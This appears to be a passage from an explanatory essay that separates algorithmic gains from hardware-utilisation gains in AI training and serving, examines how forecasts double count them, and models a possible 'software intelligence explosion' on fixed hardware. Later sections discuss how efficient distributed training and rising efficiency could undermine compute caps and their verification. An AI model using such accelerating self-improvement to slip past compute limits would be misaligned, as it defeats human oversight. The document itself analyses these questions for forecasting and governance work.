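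In the speedrun, by contrast, most of the changes in the table above reduce the operations needed to reach the target. Only the faster data loading is clearly a utilisation gain, probably because earlier contestants had left little room to improve utilisation. But the algorithmic gains came from adjusting known methods and were also small.

Agents have had at least one larger success with learning methods. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.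 The experiment also measured the quality of supervision, not the number of operations saved.

The public record may understate what AI systems contribute to learning methods, since companies have good reason to keep better training recipes secret. It also leaves out most failures. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 and that its engineers merge 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but neither figure measures how many operations or chip-hours the code saved. The company says the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its models were improving faster than before, but attributed this to factors other than AI-accelerated research.

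## How forecasts count the two gains and where each might stop

Many forecasts of AI progress multiply the growth in computing power by a yearly rate for everything else that makes AI cheaper. One such rate comes from Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which uses the compute multiplier described earlier. With a multiplier of 2, a developer might reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei writes that every leading AI company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2 and once in a while one of about 10.

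The term covers both algorithmic and utilisation gains, and Amodei adds that new hardware generations have the same effect. In 2020, his team estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.68 times per year. He thinks it has sped up since and notes that the 2020 figure left out efficiency and hardware. He guesses that the figure is now about 4 times per year.

### How a forecast can count one gain twice

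In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that much of this factor of 4 is double counting. One of his examples is the company mentioned earlier, whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% on a larger cluster and then recovers.

Suppose the company went from 1,000 chips to 4,000, and its utilisation fell from 60% to 40% before recovering to 60%. Its useful output rose from the equivalent of 600 fully busy chips to 2,400, a factor of 4. A forecaster who multiplies the fourfold growth in chips by the 1.5-fold recovery in utilisation gets 6, because this counts the recovery but not the earlier loss. Including both gives 4 × (40/60) × 1.5 = 4.

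His other example is the new chip whose faster low-precision arithmetic lowers the price by a factor of 1.3. Counting that price drop as both hardware and algorithmic progress gives 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. If a forecaster repeated this mistake every year, the forecast would be too high by a factor of 3.7 after five years.

To avoid both errors, forecasters must first decide how to measure compute. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in Llama 3.1's training already reflect its utilisation of about 40%, so a forecast based on operations should add only algorithmic gains. A forecast based on the number of chips and their peak speed should add both algorithmic gains and the net change in utilisation, including any losses.

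### What Amodei's factor of 4 might mean

Byrnes also objects to the size of the factor. Amodei has worked mainly on Transformer-based language models for at least seven years, and a factor of 4 per year for seven years comes to about 16,000. Byrnes thinks the essay implies a factor of at least 3,000, and he can't find gains that large. He acknowledges, though, that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows more about training them than almost anyone.

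One commenter replied that Amodei was only guessing the current rate. This matters a lot for the total. If the rate was 1.68 times per year until early 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 by early 2025, the gain over seven years would be about 330 times. Byrnes doubts that progress sped up so much, because more easy improvements were left to find in 2020. He also notes that just three of the "very large" multipliers would give 1,000. Amodei's essay seems to fall in between, since he describes 4 times per year as a historical trend but names only 2023 and 2024 as examples.

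Another commenter assumed that the multipliers include better training data. Byrnes accepts that they might, although Amodei's wording doesn't suggest it. The multipliers probably don't include reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which Amodei discusses separately as a change of paradigm.

Whether Amodei is double counting also depends on how he uses the number, which is to compare training costs in dollars. He reasons that if costs fall fourfold in a year and DeepSeek-V3 is about half as far along the curve as the best American models, a training cost 8 times lower would be normal. Hardware, utilisation and algorithms all belong in a comparison of cost, and he never multiplies the result by growth in compute. If hardware improves by 30% per year, the rate Byrnes uses, a fourfold total leaves a factor of about 3.1 for everything else. On this reading, double counting happens only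 when a forecaster multiplies the 4 by the growth in chips or operations.

### Why estimates of 20, 3 and 2 can all be right

Estimates of the gain from optimisations depend on the baseline, as the GPT-2 comparisons showed. Byrnes estimates a 20-fold gain from a careless start and 3-fold later, while a critic estimates 2-fold from reported MFU.

Byrnes asks how much faster software can get with the chips and the model held fixed, while the critic compares successive runs, each on different chips. Suppose a company buys three generations of chips, and each time its software starts at 20% of peak and improves to 40%. Its engineers have doubled the software's speed on each generation, and the three doublings multiply to a factor of 8. Yet the company's best utilisation was 40% on every generation, so a record of its MFU across generations would show no gain.

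An operator deciding whether to hire kernel engineers needs the factor for a fixed setup. The comparison between successive runs is better for a long-run forecast that already includes growth in peak FLOP/s.

Byrnes' figures imply that utilisation starts low, since a 20-fold gain is possible only from 5% of peak or less, and a 3-fold gain only from 33% or less. Reported utilisation in the large runs of 2022–2025 was 38–55%, so a developer at that level could achieve a 3-fold gain only by also using lower precision.

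The critic adds that the speedups from individual optimisations don't multiply. If attention takes 30 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond step and communication takes 20, making attention 3 times faster and communication 2 times faster saves 20 + 10 = 30 milliseconds. The whole step becomes 1.43 times faster, whereas multiplying the two speedups would give 6.

### How much utilisation and precision have left

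A training run at 40% MFU can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from utilisation. The practical limit is lower because even large matrix multiplications, which suit chips best, often reach only 75–90% of the advertised peak. Matching Google's 72% on 1,024 TPUs would be a gain of a factor of 1.8. A company can also gain a little from fewer interruptions and better scheduling, but a run that already spends 90% of its time on useful work can gain at most another factor of 1.11 this way.

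Decoding often runs at a few percent of peak, but the time spent reading memory can limit how much it improves. In the earlier example of a 13-billion-parameter model on an H100, a batch of 33 full-length requests produced about 1,400 tokens per second at 3.9% of peak. The chip needs about 0.48 milliseconds to read each request's KV cache for every new token, so even with enough memory for an unlimited batch, it couldn't produce more than about 2,100 tokens per second. That is just under 6% of peak and a gain of only 1.5 times, far short of the roughly 25 times needed to reach peak. Each user would also wait longer as the batch grew.

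Speculative decoding raises this limit because one read of the cache serves several tokens. With 3.7 tokens per read, as in the earlier example, and a draft model that adds no overhead, the total gain could reach 5.5. A smaller cache would raise it further, but shrinking the cache usually means changing the model, as DeepSeek did with latent attention.

Precision can also fall only so far, because a number needs at least one bit. Going from 16 bits to 1 takes four halvings, so if each halving doubled the speed, the total gain would be 16-fold. A developer who already trains with 8-bit numbers has used one of the four. Existing chips also limit the gain, since they don't all support fast arithmetic on very short numbers. Rounding does more damage as the numbers get shorter, as with DeepSeek-R1's 4-bit cache.

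A 16-bit training run at 40% utilisation could gain at most a factor of 2.5 from utilisation and 16 from precision, or 40 combined. At 4 times per year, these gains would run out in less than three years, even if the full factor of 40 were achievable.

### Is there a ceiling on algorithmic gains?

For some problems, mathematicians have proved a minimum number of operations. Sorting n items by comparing pairs takes at least about n log₂ n comparisons in the worst case, and known methods come close to that. Nobody has proved a useful minimum for training a language model to a given level of performance.

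Other algorithms have improved at widely varying rates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a survey of many classes of algorithms working on large datasets. Nearly half had hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average.

Eth and Davidson expect a limit but see no reason for it to lie just above human ability. They argue that the first AI systems able to do all AI research will probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up. If so, much more efficient learning is physically possible. But the comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, and it doesn't show whether researchers could find such a method or run it on today's chips.

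Byrnes describes two views of how this kind of research goes. The first, which he loosely associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that people working on a machine-learning problem quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Christiano guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly match that year's machine learning in about three years. The second view is that thousands of person-years of work would uncover orders-of-magnitude improvements.

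Byrnes thinks language models support the first view, because he finds that core learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself, have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% per year. He calls this weak evidence, and he expects some future kind of AI to learn very differently, so his ceiling applies only to language models. A commenter objected that his estimate relies on small experiments, which may miss methods that help only large models.

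### What changes when a forecast separates them

Suppose that over the past year the chip time needed to reach a given result on the same hardware fell fourfold. A factor of 2.8 came from using fewer operations, and a factor of 1.43 came from raising utilisation from 28% to 40%. Extending the total for five years gives a gain of 4⁵ = 1,024. But utilisation would have to rise to 57%, then 82%, then 117% in the third year, which is impossible. If the number of operations keeps falling 2.8-fold a year and utilisation rises from 40% to 100%, the five-year gain is 2.8⁵ × 2.5 ≈ 430.

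So lumping the two together overstates the gain by a factor of 2.4 in this example. That is a real error, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about algorithmic gains. Estimates made in 2026 differ enormously over five years:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | If it continued for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms after the Transformer | 1.3 | 4 |
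| Forethought, fixed training budget | Algorithms at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9 | 25 |
| Forethought, growing training budget | Algorithms, including gains that depend on scale | 3.3 | 380 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including better data and post-training | 10 | 100,000 |

None of these is strictly a forecast, and the last column only extends past rates. They also cover different things, so they don't all contradict each other. Byrnes separates utilisation most clearly, by treating optimisations as work with a ceiling and leaving them out of the yearly rate. Forethought's two rows separate gains by whether they need larger training runs, a distinction that matters more when hardware is fixed.

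### Could AI research accelerate on fixed hardware?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would then improve the software further. If progress keeps getting faster, Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion.

Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, it takes three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and progress accelerates.

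They summarise this in a number r, which is how many times software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling then takes

**2^(1/r − 1) × the time of the doubling before**

If the first doubling takes a month, the model gives these results:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | Three doublings after 7 months, a fourth after 15 |
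| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 30-fold in just under a year |
| 1 | The same | About 4,000-fold in a year |
| 2 | 29% shorter | No limit within 3.4 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | No limit within 2.7 months |

The last two rows can't literally happen, because progress would slow as software approached physical limits. The row for 0.7 shows that software could improve very quickly for a year even without an explosion.

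To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare past growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate is 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. After adding gains that these studies leave out, such as new capabilities and post-training, Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4.

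They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because in the past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. That range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. They still think an explosion is fairly likely if hardware stays constant and people don't intervene, since more efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

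#### The case against

Methods whose benefit grows with scale weaken this argument. Forethought's estimate of the yearly gain drops from 3.3 to 1.9 when the training budget stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes the underlying experiments as evidence that software alone would bring fairly modest gains until developers add much more compute. But frontier companies with a fixed stock of chips could keep training at a much larger scale than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the lower estimate doesn't quite match their situation.

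Training time also limits how fast the loop can run, since each new generation of AI may need months of training. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a 10-fold gain for training a better model. They expect this bottleneck to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

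The evidence on r is also weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the case relies on weak data and misspecified models, and that targeted experiments would be the best way forward. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, the estimate of r depends heavily on which research costs are counted. By METR's labour costs, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 3 took about $54,000 of work, and cutting it from 3 minutes to 1.43 took about $185,000. Total effort therefore rose 4.4-fold while speed roughly doubled, which gives an r of about 0.5. But the first figure excludes the research behind techniques that contestants took from published papers. If the true cost of that stage was ten times higher, r would be about 2.5.

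#### Where utilisation comes in

Eth and Davidson count "efficiency tweaks" as software and don't set a separate ceiling for utilisation. They include it in their estimate that software doubles about every 6 months, which is an average of two figures. The 8-month doubling for training counts operations, so it excludes utilisation. The roughly 4-month doubling for running models is based on prices, so it includes utilisation, along with cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They also raise their estimate of r, partly because of methods that let models produce tokens faster, such as lowering precision, which can be halved only a few more times.

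On fixed hardware, engineers would keep every utilisation gain, since no new chips would arrive to lower the percentage again. But going from 40% to 100% utilisation is only 1.3 doublings. With r at 2 and a first doubling of one month, software progress would exceed that in about five weeks, so utilisation could help early on but continued progress would depend on algorithmic gains.

Serving efficiency also matters here, because AI systems doing research would spend much of their time generating tokens. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Such an estimate can be too high if it counts only operations. If training reaches 40% of peak and decoding 14%, as in DeepSeek's service, the chips could run about a third as many copies as the operation count implies. Better batching would let the same chips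 run more copies, up to the limits of memory and latency.

### What the difference means for limits on compute

Both kinds of gain weaken a cap on chips, but only algorithmic gains weaken a cap on training FLOP. The table shows how much the effective compute of the largest allowed training run would grow under each cap, with training time fixed under the chip cap. It assumes the FLOP cap counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

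| Change | Cap on training FLOP | Cap on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 80% | 1 | 2 |
| Lower precision doubles usable peak speed | 1 | 2 |
| Training needs a third of the operations | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 12 |

If algorithmic gains continued at a factor of 3 per year, a government that wanted to keep the same capability out of reach would have to lower a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years. Gains in utilisation and precision would also weaken a cap on chips, but only until they reach their ceilings.

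Utilisation still matters for enforcing a cap on FLOP, because inspectors can count chips more easily than operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The number of chip-hours a run needs depends on utilisation. On chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 2.8 million at 100%. An inspector who assumed 40% could miss a violation by a developer with better software, so it is safest to assume 100%.

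Scher and Thiergart also consider a rule that would work by keeping utilisation low. Inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only very slowly with the outside. The groups could still serve text to users, but large training runs across many of them would be inefficient because the chips would spend most of their time waiting for gradients. Software that trains models efficiently over slow links would weaken this rule, even if it did not reduce the number of operations needed. Scher and Thiergart list progress in such distributed training, along with algorithmic progress, among the main difficulties for verification.

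A limit on chips can still be useful when efficiency improves. Amodei argues that developers in all countries soon adopt each other's methods and use the efficiency gains to build better models, so the number of chips still decides who leads. If two developers have the same software and one has ten times the chips, a threefold efficiency gain for both still leaves that developer with about ten times the effective computing power. A limit on chips can therefore preserve a lead for longer than it can keep a particular capability out of reach.

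If software improved as fast as in the upper half of Eth and Davidson's range, any fixed compute threshold would soon be out of date. They suggest that companies measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted third parties. Companies could also agree not to exceed some pace, such as five times the recent rate, without extra safeguards. For the measurements to be useful, companies would have to report algorithmic and utilisation gains separately, because a jump in utilisation will soon reach its ceiling, while algorithmic gains might continue.
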